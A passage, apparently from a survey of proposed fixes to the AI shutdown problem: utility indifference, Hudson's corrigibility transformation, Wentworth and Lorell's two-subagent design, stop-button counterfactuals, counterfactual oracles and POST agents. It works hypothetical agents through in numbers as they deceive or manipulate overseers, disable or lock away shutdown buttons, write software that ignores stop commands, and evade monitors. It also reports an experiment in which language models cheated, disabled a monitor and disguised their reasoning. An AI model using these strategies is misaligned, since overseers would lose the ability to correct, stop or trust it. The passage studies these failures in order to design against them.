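| Reassure | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Alarm | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

The agent leaves the person alone, and would even if the other acts had only a tiny downside. Thornley's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent has no preference between what it expects if she presses the button and what it expects if she doesn't.

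Besides raising the value of shutdown to 10, the formula recalculates the payment when circumstances change. Suppose the agent gets an opportunity that makes running on worth 15. With a fixed payment of 6, leaving her alone would be worth 12.5 and reassuring her 14, so the agent would reassure her. The formula instead raises the payment to 11, and the agent leaves her alone.

The payment also handles a case that LCDT gets wrong. An LCDT agent would give up 0.5 to disconnect the shutdown button. With the payment, the agent would leave the button alone, because that is worth 10 and disconnecting it is worth 9.5. But the payment doesn't make the agent reluctant to influence her. If alarming her cost nothing and saved 0.1 in electricity, Alarm would be worth 10.1, and the agent would alarm her, as an LCDT agent would.

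### Managing the news

The formula treats the agent's act as set from outside, but it treats the absence of a press as an observation, and so as evidence about what caused it. An agent can exploit this by choosing what causes a press.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can simply watch, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, whether anyone presses has nothing to do with the coin, so its expected utility is

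0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

With the arm in place, no press means that the coin landed heads, so the agent's utility given no press is 10. After tails, the payment raises its shutdown utility to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the agent now also shuts down.

The good outcome can be as unlikely as you like. Suppose a lottery ticket costs the agent 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. If the agent makes sure that a losing ticket triggers a shutdown, then it has won in every case where the shutdown button isn't pressed. Judged on those cases alone, buying the ticket appears to gain it 999, so the agent buys the ticket and almost certainly gets shut down.

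An agent that can't reach its own button might use people in place of the mechanical arm, by committing itself to cause damage whenever things go badly so that the programmers press the button. The opposite motive, to avoid a press when things go well, is more worrying for an overseer. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent finds a shortcut that raises the value of continuing to run from 10 to 20, and that the overseer presses whenever she sees it take one. Conditional on no press, the agent expects 10. If it hides its shortcuts and she then presses at random half the time, it expects 15, so it gains 5 by deceiving her even though she presses just as often. The payment removes the agent's motive to change how likely she is to press, but not its motive to change what she responds to.

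Soares and his co-authors compare this with evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* takes this approach. Its agent plans as if something outside the situation had set the button, so that no arm or overseer could affect it.

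### No reason to prepare for shutdown

Soares and colleagues think another failure is harder to fix. The agent might, for example, be writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command would reduce its normal utility by 0.01. If somebody presses the shutdown button and the machines keep running, its shutdown utility will be −1,000 instead of 4.

| Software | Normal utility without a press | Shutdown utility | Payment | Expected utility |
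|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 9.99 | 4 | 5.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes software that ignores the command, because the compensation makes up for all the damage. Soares and his co-authors prove that it will do this however small the saving and however large the damage. It also wouldn't use any resources to repair a broken button or to make its successors obey one. This is because the agent is made to behave like an ordinary maximiser of N until somebody presses the button, and such a maximiser has no use for a shutdown mechanism.

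Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains how the payment affects an agent that makes many decisions and can rewrite its own program. The payment changes with the agent's situation. If the agent judges its later choices by today's payment, it will disapprove of what its later versions do. If it takes the later payments into account, those payments will compensate it for anything that makes shutdown go worse, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

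The payment also has to match what the system could expect from avoiding shutdown altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a naive version that, on shutdown, pays the system what it would have expected from carrying on from the place where the button is. The system may still go out of its way to avoid that place. If it expects 8 once it gets there but 9 from another route, a payment that brings shutdown up to 8 won't stop it taking the other route.

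Even a perfect payment depends on a good definition of shutdown. Soares and his co-authors ask whether an agent that has started constructing a building should stop its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or dismantle what it has built, which might mean staying active for days.

### Giving both cases a fixed weight

One way to make the agent care about shutdown is to drop the payment and fix the weight of each case. Arbital describes an agent that maximises

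0.75 × E[N | no press, do(a)] + 0.25 × E[S | press, do(a)],

whatever the real chance of a press. This agent would make the machines stop on command, because a quarter of its concern is for what happens after a press. It would still manage the news, though. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. If the agent arranges for a press exactly when the asteroid hits, it will act as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

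The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent look for an act that is best given some assumed probability of a press and that also makes this probability correct. In the asteroid case there may be no such act. If the agent assumes a press is unlikely, it does best to tie the button to a hit, which makes a press 99% likely. If it assumes a press is 99% likely, it does best to tie the button to a miss, which makes a press only 1% likely. Their actual proposal therefore sets the button from outside.

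### Armstrong and O'Rourke's variants

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) compares several methods on a robot that works at a concert. At the door, the robot decides who gets a wristband marking them as old enough to drink. Later it serves at the bar, where its reward is 1 for giving a drink to someone with a wristband and -1 for giving one to someone without. Half of the people are old enough, and two-thirds of them look their true age. The robot loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks one person in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward.

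The robot gives a wristband to everybody and serves everybody who still has one, because this earns it 0.99 per person. It would earn only about 0.5 if it gave wristbands just to people who looked old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its expected probability. The robot can rig whether someone has a wristband but not their age.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *policy counterfactual* replaces the riggable event with what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. The robot is rewarded according to whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. That depends only on the person's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. In the overseer example, the agent's reward could depend on whether she would have pressed the button if the agent had left her alone.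 The agent would then gain nothing by reassuring her, but actually pressing the button might also be pointless, since the agent would be following the hypothetical press. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable where people want real control.

The *causal counterfactual* is meant to give them that control. It bases the reward on rare events that the agent can neither influence nor distinguish from the ordinary case. For the robot, these are the human checks. For a shutdown button, a hidden mechanism could override everyone 1% of the time and decide at random whether the button is pressed, and the agent's utility could count only those occasions. An agent that saw the button pressed would have to act as if the mechanism had pressed it, so it would also shut down when the overseer pressed it. It would gain nothing from influencing her, because her decisions don't affect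 its utility. Tying the button to a coin wouldn't help it, since the mechanism ignores the coin. Because the button is pressed on some of the occasions that count, the agent would have a reason to prepare for shutdown.

This repairs both of the main failures of the 2015 formula, but the conditions are strict. The agent must never become certain that the mechanism was inactive, because it would then have nothing to aim for. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a related method of Taylor's called causal indifference improves on utility indifference by giving the agent a reason to be ready to follow shutdown instructions and to avoid building incorrigible subagents, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

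*Effective disbelief* makes an agent behave as if some event could never happen, by giving it the same reward whenever the event does happen. If an agent gets a constant reward when a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because the bet affects its reward only when the coin lands tails. Similarly, if the concert robot gets a constant reward whenever no human checks its work, it hands out wristbands as if a check were certain. An overseer could use this to get honest work from an agent she rarely inspects. The method requires an event that the agent can't influence. If the agent could affect whether she inspected its work, it would have a motive to bring about whichever case gave it more reward.

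The *corrective reward* is closest to the original idea and applies to any change of goal. An agent that is about to switch from reward R to reward R′ receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected from continuing with R, and V(R′) is what it now expects from R′. The payment cancels everything the robot could gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so at the door it thinks only about getting people's ages right. But it also cancels the value of useful preparation, so an agent about to switch to a shutdown goal would still neglect its off switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the payment isn't stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose by it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), which would give the agent a small reason to keep it.

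### Learning what people want, and learning while interrupted

Agents that learn their values from people face the same problem when they decide what to ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each view equal weight. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks, it expects to be told "cake", and it will then bake a cake and fully value it, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and half value them, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Such an agent might also ask leading questions, or wait until people were tired. A compensating payment removes this motive because the agent then gains nothing by hastening or preventing a change in its values. It pursues its old values until the change and its new ones afterwards.

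Some learning agents need no payment. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong 2017) treats an interruption as a change of policy that leaves the reward unchanged, so the payment is the difference between what the agent expects under its own policy and under the one people impose. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of a situation by assuming that it will take the best available act next, even if somebody is about to stop it. Interruptions therefore don't lower its estimates, and the payment is zero. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the act the agent takes next, so a Sarsa agent may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. This can be solved by updating its estimates as if nobody had interrupted it. According to Arbital, these results assume an agent that can't modify itself, so they don't show that an agent would keep its off switch.

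### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

The most developed recent version of the idea comes from Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which he revised in August 2026. Instead of asking what the agent would get if nobody pressed the button, he asks what it would get if it could refuse to shut down. His method has four parts:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal at no cost.
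2. For each act, the agent predicts how much reward it would earn in the long run, under its original goal, if it refused.
3. It receives this predicted amount as soon as it chooses the act, whether it refuses or not, and cares about no later reward.
4. It receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

In the overseer example, the prediction is 10 for Leave and 9.5 for Reassure and Alarm. If δ is 0.1, the agent does best by leaving her alone and accepting her decision, which gives it 10.1. Utility indifference gives the same predictions but treats the coin differently. Under this method, if the agent builds the arm and refuses to shut down after the coin lands tails, it still gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, minus any utility the agent loses by building it.

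Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance until somebody requests a change. The proof about performance assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if the overseer inspects the goal before granting access. Hudson expects his agents to benefit when it fails, because people would be more willing to cooperate with them.

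The basic method still gives the agent no reason to make its machines stop on command, since an agent that refuses to shut down doesn't need them to stop. By the same reasoning, the agent wouldn't use any resources to repair a broken button. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse changes to its successors too, and adds a penalty for creating any successor that isn't corrigible. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain by creating one. Whoever applies it also has to know which acts create such successors, and Hudson doesn't fully define them.

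The method also relies on the agent caring only about its present reward. An agent that follows EDT or FDT would consider its correlation with its later versions, so it might refuse a shutdown to let them keep earning reward.

Hudson first tested the method by training small agents in grid worlds. In one, two kinds of square could trigger a shutdown signal as an agent moved toward a target. Only one kind was an official channel for these requests, and the agent could disable either kind by pressing a button. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unofficial kind and to accept any request through the official one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. Hudson explains that an agent that can't refuse a request has a reason to prevent it, while one rewarded for accepting has a reason to trigger requests. In another grid world,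 a large reward for accepting changes worked nearly as well as the transformation, though agents trained this way often passed up good fruit to go where a change was likely.

He then gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they meant to cheat. The table gives averages for the three models.

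| What the model was told | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, and the monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models went on cheating but almost entirely stopped trying to avoid being caught, which is what the transformation should produce. But Hudson only described the goal in a prompt, so the result shows that the models can follow such a description, not that training would give them the goal. He expects training to work better but hasn't tried it on language models.

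The transformation doesn't stop an agent from influencing people as a side effect of pursuing something else. If an action that alarms the overseer saves 0.1 in electricity, the agent still takes it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might prevent a shutdown in this way, and suggests combining his method with research on agents that avoid large side effects. The agent also has no reason of its own to tell the overseer what she needs to know to press the button at the right time, which matters most when she is easy to mislead.

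## Planning as if the person's choice were set from outside

Utility indifference fails in the coin-toss example because the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence that the coin landed heads. An agent can avoid this mistake by planning as if something outside the situation had set the button, much as a technician sets off an alarm to test it. It compares its acts under do(unpressed), under do(pressed), or under both. Its planning model then has no arrow into the button, so its acts in the model can't affect whether the button is pressed.

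In the overseer example, Leave is worth 10 under do(unpressed) and 4 under do(pressed), while Reassure and Alarm are each worth 9.5 under the first and 3.5 under the second, so the agent leaves the overseer alone in both cases. The agent gains nothing from the mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. Under do(unpressed) the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

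An agent that planned only under do(unpressed) would still have no reason to prepare for shutdown. If it wrote software for heavy machinery, it would save 0.01 by making the machines ignore the stop command, since in its model nobody ever gives one. If it planned only under do(pressed), it would do little except prepare to shut down. Designers therefore need a way to combine the two models. They also have to decide whether the agent should treat the button as fixed, or the person's wish to press it.

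### Two subagents with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell build one agent out of two smaller ones. As in the design of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts before and after a possible press, and has a utility function N for its work and another, S, for shutdown. The design has four parts:

1. A working subagent prefers acts with a high E[N | do(unpressed), observations].
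2. A shutdown subagent prefers acts with a high E[S | do(pressed), observations].
3. Both must agree on each act. If either vetoes it, the agent takes a default act, such as doing nothing.
4. The subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts with each other.

The working subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, so it expects to lose nothing by promising to obey the shutdown subagent after a press. The shutdown subagent is just as sure of a press, so it promises to obey the working subagent if there isn't one. Once they see the button, the shutdown subagent has complete control of the agent if it was pressed, and the working subagent does otherwise.

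The veto gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose the default is to write no software for the machines, and this is worth 8 to the working subagent and 3 to the shutdown subagent.

| Act | Value to working subagent | Value to shutdown subagent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write nothing | 8 | 3 | Default |
| Write software that stops on command | 9.99 | 4 | Both accept |
| Write software that ignores the command | 10 | −1,000 | Shutdown subagent vetoes |

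Under utility indifference, the compensating term offset the loss of 1,000, so the agent wrote the dangerous software. Here nothing offsets the loss for the shutdown subagent, so it blocks the software. It would also veto a successor that pursued N forever, unless that successor happened to score at least as well on S as the default.

Wentworth and Lorell also claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, because neither subagent's model contains any way to affect it. They are less confident of this than of their other claims. The agent might acquire a motive to manipulate the button by making bets with outsiders who plan with an accurate model.

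The agent's behavior depends heavily on the default. If doing nothing were worth 5 to the shutdown subagent instead of 3, that subagent would veto both kinds of software and the agent would never do work. One commenter thought that finding a suitable default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. The subagents also have to divide the gains from cooperating. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the working subagent, but another commenter pointed out that any subagent with a veto can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share.

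### More than one chance to press

With only two subagents, the agent is safe for a single round. A commenter described how the subagents might agree to build a successor that checks the button once and then permanently obeys whichever subagent matches the button's state. If nobody presses the button in the first round, this successor pursues N, has no use for the button, and eventually destroys it.

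Wentworth and Lorell propose handling a button that people can press at any time with one subagent for each time T at which the first press might come. Each of these subagents plans under do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), and one more plans as if nobody ever presses. The subagent that plans as if the first press comes in the second round should veto a successor that stops checking the button after the first round.

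The number of subagents grows quickly if people can do more than stop the agent. Twenty yes-or-no instructions make about a million possible sequences, each with its own subagent. If each subagent had an independent one-in-a-million chance of vetoing a plan, at least one would veto about 65% of plans. Someone replied that subagents for neighbouring times would want nearly the same thing, so it might be possible to merge them. The commenter who had raised the problem found this plausible for the timing of a shutdown, but not for open-ended requests such as building a power plant or baking a cake.

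### The outside bettor

An agent that plans with a false model can lose money betting against anyone with a true one. A commenter pointed out that this agent will bet heavily that the button is independent of the person pressing it.

To see how this could happen, suppose the overseer reaches for the button half the time, and it goes down exactly when she does. A bettor offers the agent 3 if her hand and the button disagree, and takes 1 if they agree. The working subagent is certain that the button will stay up, so it expects a disagreement whenever she reaches for it. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will go down, so it expects a disagreement whenever she doesn't. Both value the bet at

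0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1,

and both accept. The agent then loses 1 every time.

Wentworth suggested adding another subagent that doesn't care what the agent does. It would use the unaltered model and try only to make money from the bets inside the agent, which would push the agent's odds towards the truth. But he had no argument either way as to whether this would bring back the motive to influence the button.

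The agent could well recover the information that its designers wanted to keep out of its plans. For example, its odds might show that reassuring the overseer cuts the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. The objection therefore stands, but Wentworth didn't think it was necessarily fatal, because he expects corrigible agents to be inefficient in at least some ways.

Other commenters objected more generally to an agent that acts on false beliefs. Wentworth replied that the subagents only plan with the altered model and needn't believe it, just as every CDT agent plans with a model in which something outside has set its own act. But cutting the arrows into the button makes a subagent misjudge what its acts will cause, while a CDT agent avoids this error because it does control the act whose arrows are cut. Wentworth also accepted that the design probably shares CDT's usual trouble with Newcomb's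 problem, and thought that a remedy would have to set the button in every simulation of the situation too.

### The veto on investment

Another objection is that the shutdown subagent would block any plan that gives up utility now to gain more later. Suppose the agent can either carry on as it is, with utilities of ⟨0, 0, 0, …⟩ in successive steps, or make an investment that brings ⟨−1, 10, 10, …⟩ if nobody shuts it down. People would usually want it to invest. But a subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step compares ⟨−1, shutdown⟩ with ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and vetoes the investment.

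Wentworth answered that those numbers belong to N, while the shutdown subagent judges by S, which may value the same events differently. If S doesn't count the initial cost, the subagent has no reason to object, so the veto isn't inevitable. Even if S did count costs, a contract might avoid the veto. The working subagent could offer to spend 2 more on brakes that make a shutdown go better by 4. The shutdown subagent would then come out ahead by 1, and the working subagent would still expect 10 at every later step.

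However, the reply requires a lot of S, which must give no weight to ordinary spending but still count the harm of a machine that won't stop. Wentworth and Lorell say they don't know how to construct either utility function.

### The lottery that makes shutdown harder

In the most ingenious objection, somebody has entered the agent in a lottery for paperclips, which it values. If it wins, it also gets control of the button. The chance of winning is 1/3, and a win is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the agent loses, both subagents get 0, and somebody presses the button half the time. The subagents must agree before the lottery what to do with the button if the agent wins.

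The commenter who proposed this calculated each subagent's expected utility by conditioning on the state of the button:

| Plan for a win | Working subagent, given no press | Shutdown subagent, given a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 |

In another case of managing the news, both subagents seem to gain by making sure that nobody presses the button after a win, since this lets the working subagent count the win and the shutdown subagent leave it out.

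The reply was that neither subagent conditions on the button. Whichever plan they choose, the working subagent expects 6/3 = 2 under do(unpressed), because the agent still wins a third of the time, and the shutdown subagent expects −2 under do(pressed). Neither gains by agreeing to protect the win. The commenter accepted this reply, and it succeeds completely.

The same commenter then raised a stronger objection, that the two subagents might lock the button in a vault full of sensors and keep people out. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's state, and people could cut the wires or stand in front of the camera. Neither subagent's model includes a person as the cause of a press, so neither has a reason to let people in. Wentworth had argued elsewhere in the discussion that both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favour it. That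 gives them a reason to protect the connection from the button to the agent, but not the overseer's access to the button.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent has no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive. Like an LCDT agent, it would also alarm the overseer if doing so saved a little electricity.

### Setting what the person wants

An earlier proposal deals with the vault by moving the intervention one step back, from the button to the person's wish to press it. *Stop button* (2021), by an author who writes as tailcalled, gives a policy π the score

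Pr(shutdown by the button | do(π), do(she wants to press)) + E[V | do(π), do(she doesn't want to press)].

V is the agent's original utility. The agent has to do well in both cases. Its policy can't affect which wish she has, but it can still affect whether she is able to act on that wish.

In the overseer example, suppose the button works, but when the overseer wants to press it she succeeds 98% of the time, because she sometimes trips on the way.

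| Policy | Chance of shutdown if she wants it | Original utility if she doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her and the button alone | 0.98 | 10 | 10.98 |
| Reassure her | 0.98 | 9.5 | 10.48 |
| Lock the button away | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button whatever she wants | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Watch her closely and press for her | 1 | 9.99 | 10.99 |

The agent has no reason to reassure her, lock up the button or press it without being asked. The last row shows a side effect that tailcalled expected. If surveillance lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, the agent will watch people for any sign that they want it to stop. tailcalled didn't think this was terrible, but would have preferred an agent less obsessed with its button.

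The scores also depend on the relative size of the two halves. If a falling object or an animal might press the button by accident 20% of the time, locking the button away would save the agent 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. That is more than the 0.98 it would lose in the other half, so the agent would lock the button away after all.

Treating a person's wish about shutdown as set from outside removes only the agent's motive to change that wish. The agent still has a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily in conditions they would choose, because a dead person can't show that she wants a shutdown. It also has a reason to influence some of their other decisions. tailcalled imagines people who trust an AI so much that they decide to destroy its shutdown button. The AI scores badly if it lets them, and well if it persuades them to keep it.

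The score does nothing about machines that keep running after the agent stops. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people press the button and the AI shuts down, but its drones keep running and turn everyone into paperclips. This outcome does well on both halves of the score. Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown subagent should have vetoed the drones.

### Monday and Tuesday

Soares doubted that an agent could ignore its influence on people's wishes and still respect those wishes. He described how an AI built to tailcalled's design might behave over two days.

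Suppose people are content to let the AI run, but its prospects worsen until it expects to score less on V than the 1 it would get for being shut down. It considers frightening them into pressing the shutdown button. It decides not to, because shutdown would be valuable only if their wish for it were set from outside, and a wish the AI had caused doesn't count.

On Tuesday, the best way for the AI to pursue V involves killing everyone. People see what it is doing and want to stop it. But the AI cares only about wishes that came from outside the normal course of events, and its own behaviour caused this one. So it locks the doors that lead to the button, following the same reasoning that made it harmless on Monday.

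tailcalled's answer concerns how designers would train the AI. They would run its policy in a simulation, with everything it does to provoke people, and at some point set the simulated people's wish to press. If the policy has locked the doors by then, they can't stop it, and it loses the first half of the score. The policy can't sense directly that an intervention has taken place. It sees only people who want to stop it, often after it has given them good reason, and it learns to let them.

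This is a good answer for Monday, since the AI gains nothing by frightening people when training fixes their wishes. For Tuesday, it shows that locking the doors is a poor policy by tailcalled's score, but not that a trained AI would keep to the better policy in the real world, where its actions affect people's wishes. An intelligent AI would have learned a good deal about cause and effect from the rest of its training and might notice the difference. Soares still saw the core of a good idea in the proposal, because an AI that assumes it can't affect whether people want a shutdown sees no benefit in deceiving them about it.

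The two-subagent design handles Tuesday differently. Under the contract between the subagents, the shutdown subagent takes control once the button is pressed, whatever the cause. But on Tuesday the people never reach the button, and the design doesn't require the agent to let them reach it.

### When people react to the agent

A few weeks later, tailcalled restated Soares's objection in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* and accepted that it seriously challenged any use of the method beyond a stop button. tailcalled's example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, designers secretly choose a food, make the simulated people say they want it, and reward the AI if those people get it. The AI learns to listen because what people say is its only evidence about which food will earn the reward.

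In training, people's remarks never depend on what the AI does. At a real meetup, somebody objects to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After this happens several times, the best explanation is that people are responding to the suggestions. Under the assumptions of its training, their objections are no longer evidence about the reward, so the AI has no reason to respect them.

More training of the same kind won't reliably prevent this. Suppose one in ten simulated objections happens to come right after a suggestion. The chance that five in a row do so is 1 in 100,000, so a policy that starts ignoring objections at that point loses almost nothing in training. Real people's objections nearly always come right after a suggestion, so the same policy would start ignoring them within an hour.

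tailcalled thinks a stop button can escape the problem because it needs only one piece of information. The AI shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to, before it has learned much about how people react. That is plausible if it does shut down so quickly. It is less reassuring for an AI that has spent months among people whose attitudes plainly depend on its conduct before anyone tries to stop it.

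None of the remedies that tailcalled considered was satisfactory. An AI that prepared for the worst possible intervention would plan for extreme cases and be of little help in ordinary ones. More realistic reactions would give the AI some control over when people respond, and tailcalled regarded even partial control as unacceptable. Making the AI short-sighted about its effect on these reactions might work, but its policy could then swing back and forth indefinitely.

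### Answers that nobody reads

Wentworth and Lorell cut the last link in the causal chain from the agent's act, through the person, to the button. The counterfactual oracle cuts the first link, between the agent's output and the person who would see it. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, but it may still affect the world because people act on its answers. An oracle with the goal of gaining power could choose answers that lead people to give it more.

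Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the design as follows. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer, o. One of two things then happens:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down at once. People read the answer only afterwards.
- Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* takes place. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

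The reward after an erasure might be −(F − o)². Writing E for an erasure, the oracle expects

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²,

where Var(F | E) is the variance of F when nobody has read the answer. The oracle can't change this variance, because an unread answer has no effect on F. It therefore does best by setting o equal to E[F | E], its honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads what it says. An answer that tricked its readers into releasing it would earn nothing, because the oracle is never rewarded when it has readers.

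The oracle has an advantage over designs that treat a button or a wish as set from outside, because its reward depends on events in which the link to its readers really is missing. It can therefore plan with a true model of the world. A bettor has no false belief to exploit, and Soares's AI would have no error to discover on Tuesday.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. With one, a company's profit became 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts but stayed well above zero when they were published.

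For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle answers 6. Once people read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy when people do read its answers would instead say 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This forecast would be exactly right because it would raise the company's profit to 75% above the baseline. The oracle gives up both this accuracy and the influence needed to achieve it.

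The erasures cause other problems. The oracle learns only from answers that nobody uses, so if one in a hundred is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 answers. The automatic system must also be hard to manipulate, and it must judge each erased answer without anyone having read it. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased.

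People also have to avoid asking again after an erasure. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first can predict that they will read the second one's answer, so the first oracle's estimate will describe a world that an oracle has influenced. Rival companies with separate oracles would have the same problem unless they arranged for erasures to happen together, since an erasure at one company wouldn't stop people from reading the others' forecasts.

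Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cares only about its reward in the present episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the design, argued that this might not be enough. An oracle could reason that if it gives a certain answer, similar oracles in the past probably gave it too, including some whose answers people read. This reasoning from correlation can give the oracle a motive to influence readers again, much as it makes short-sighted agents cooperate with their predecessors. The design seems to need an oracle that both follows CDT and ignores the future.

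Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that seem safe. This limits how much the oracle can persuade people, but it can still choose the answer that its readers will make come true. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy the share for that reason. The more recent proposals for consequence-invariant training more closely resemble the counterfactual oracle, though they don't rely on hiding answers from people.

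Erasure is harder to apply to an agent that works alongside people. One participant in the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles* doubted that adding erasure to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would make a system safer or reduce its incentive to manipulate people. Such a system learns from a person's responses, and a person cannot respond to actions they haven't seen.

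## Having no preference about when one is shut down

An agent can also have an accurate model of the overseer, receive no compensation for shutdown, and still have no reason to influence her decision. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to achieve this by training the agent to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a POST agent that collects coins prefers two coins to one if it shuts down at noon either way, but it has no preference between collecting two coins and shutting down at noon and collecting ten and shutting down at midnight.

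### Lacking a preference and being indifferent

A shopper who is indifferent between two copies of the same novel will choose whichever copy comes with a free bookmark. The same shopper might have no preference between a novel and a concert ticket, and still have none when a bookmark is added to the novel. We can therefore test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the improved option, while someone who still has no preference has incomplete preferences, which neither rank the two options nor treat them as equally good.

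An indifferent agent would have a reason to stay on if a long history contained even one extra coin, whereas a POST agent would have no such reason however many coins were added. This is why Thornley's theorem about agents that tamper with their shutdown buttons doesn't apply to POST agents.

No single utility function can represent such preferences. In the overseer example, the 10 for continuing to run and the 4 for shutdown belong to separate rankings, so the difference of 6 no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer continuing to run over shutdown.

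In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. They argue that this fits how we describe people, since somebody who preferred A to B but chose A only 70% of the time would be deliberately taking the worse option the other 30%. Some economists instead define a lack of preference as sticking with the status quo, but not every choice has a status quo.

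### Choosing under uncertainty

POST compares histories whose lengths are known. In the overseer example, every act leaves some chance of either length, so the agent needs a further principle. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) argue for one in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They imagine a person who freely decides between two options by tossing a coin, and then pays to bias the coin. The payment makes no sense, because the person could have chosen an option directly. Thornley and colleagues expect training to teach capable agents not to waste resources like this.

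Let X be an early shutdown and Y a late one, with no preference between them, and let X⁻ and Y⁻ be slightly worse versions of each. For any probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1, the agent should prefer

pX + (1 − p)Y to qX⁻ + (1 − q)Y⁻.

The agent won't accept a loss at both lengths to change how likely each one is. Thornley calls the general condition Neutrality: if two options leave the same lengths possible, and one is better at some length and no worse at any other, the agent chooses that one.

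| Act | Utility if she presses | Utility if she doesn't | Sum | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Reassure | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13 | 8.9 |
| Alarm | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13 | 4.1 |

Leaving the overseer alone is better by 0.5 whether or not she presses the button, so the agent does that. It knows that reassuring her would cut the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, but it won't give up 0.5 in value to make a press less likely.

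The sums in the table belong to a stronger principle, Neutrality+, which also covers options that are better at some lengths and worse at others. If L is the set of lengths that both options leave possible, the agent chooses the option with the higher value of

Σ u(X | l), summed over every l in L,

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the history has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies this principle. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. The scale of utility at each length determines how much that length counts.

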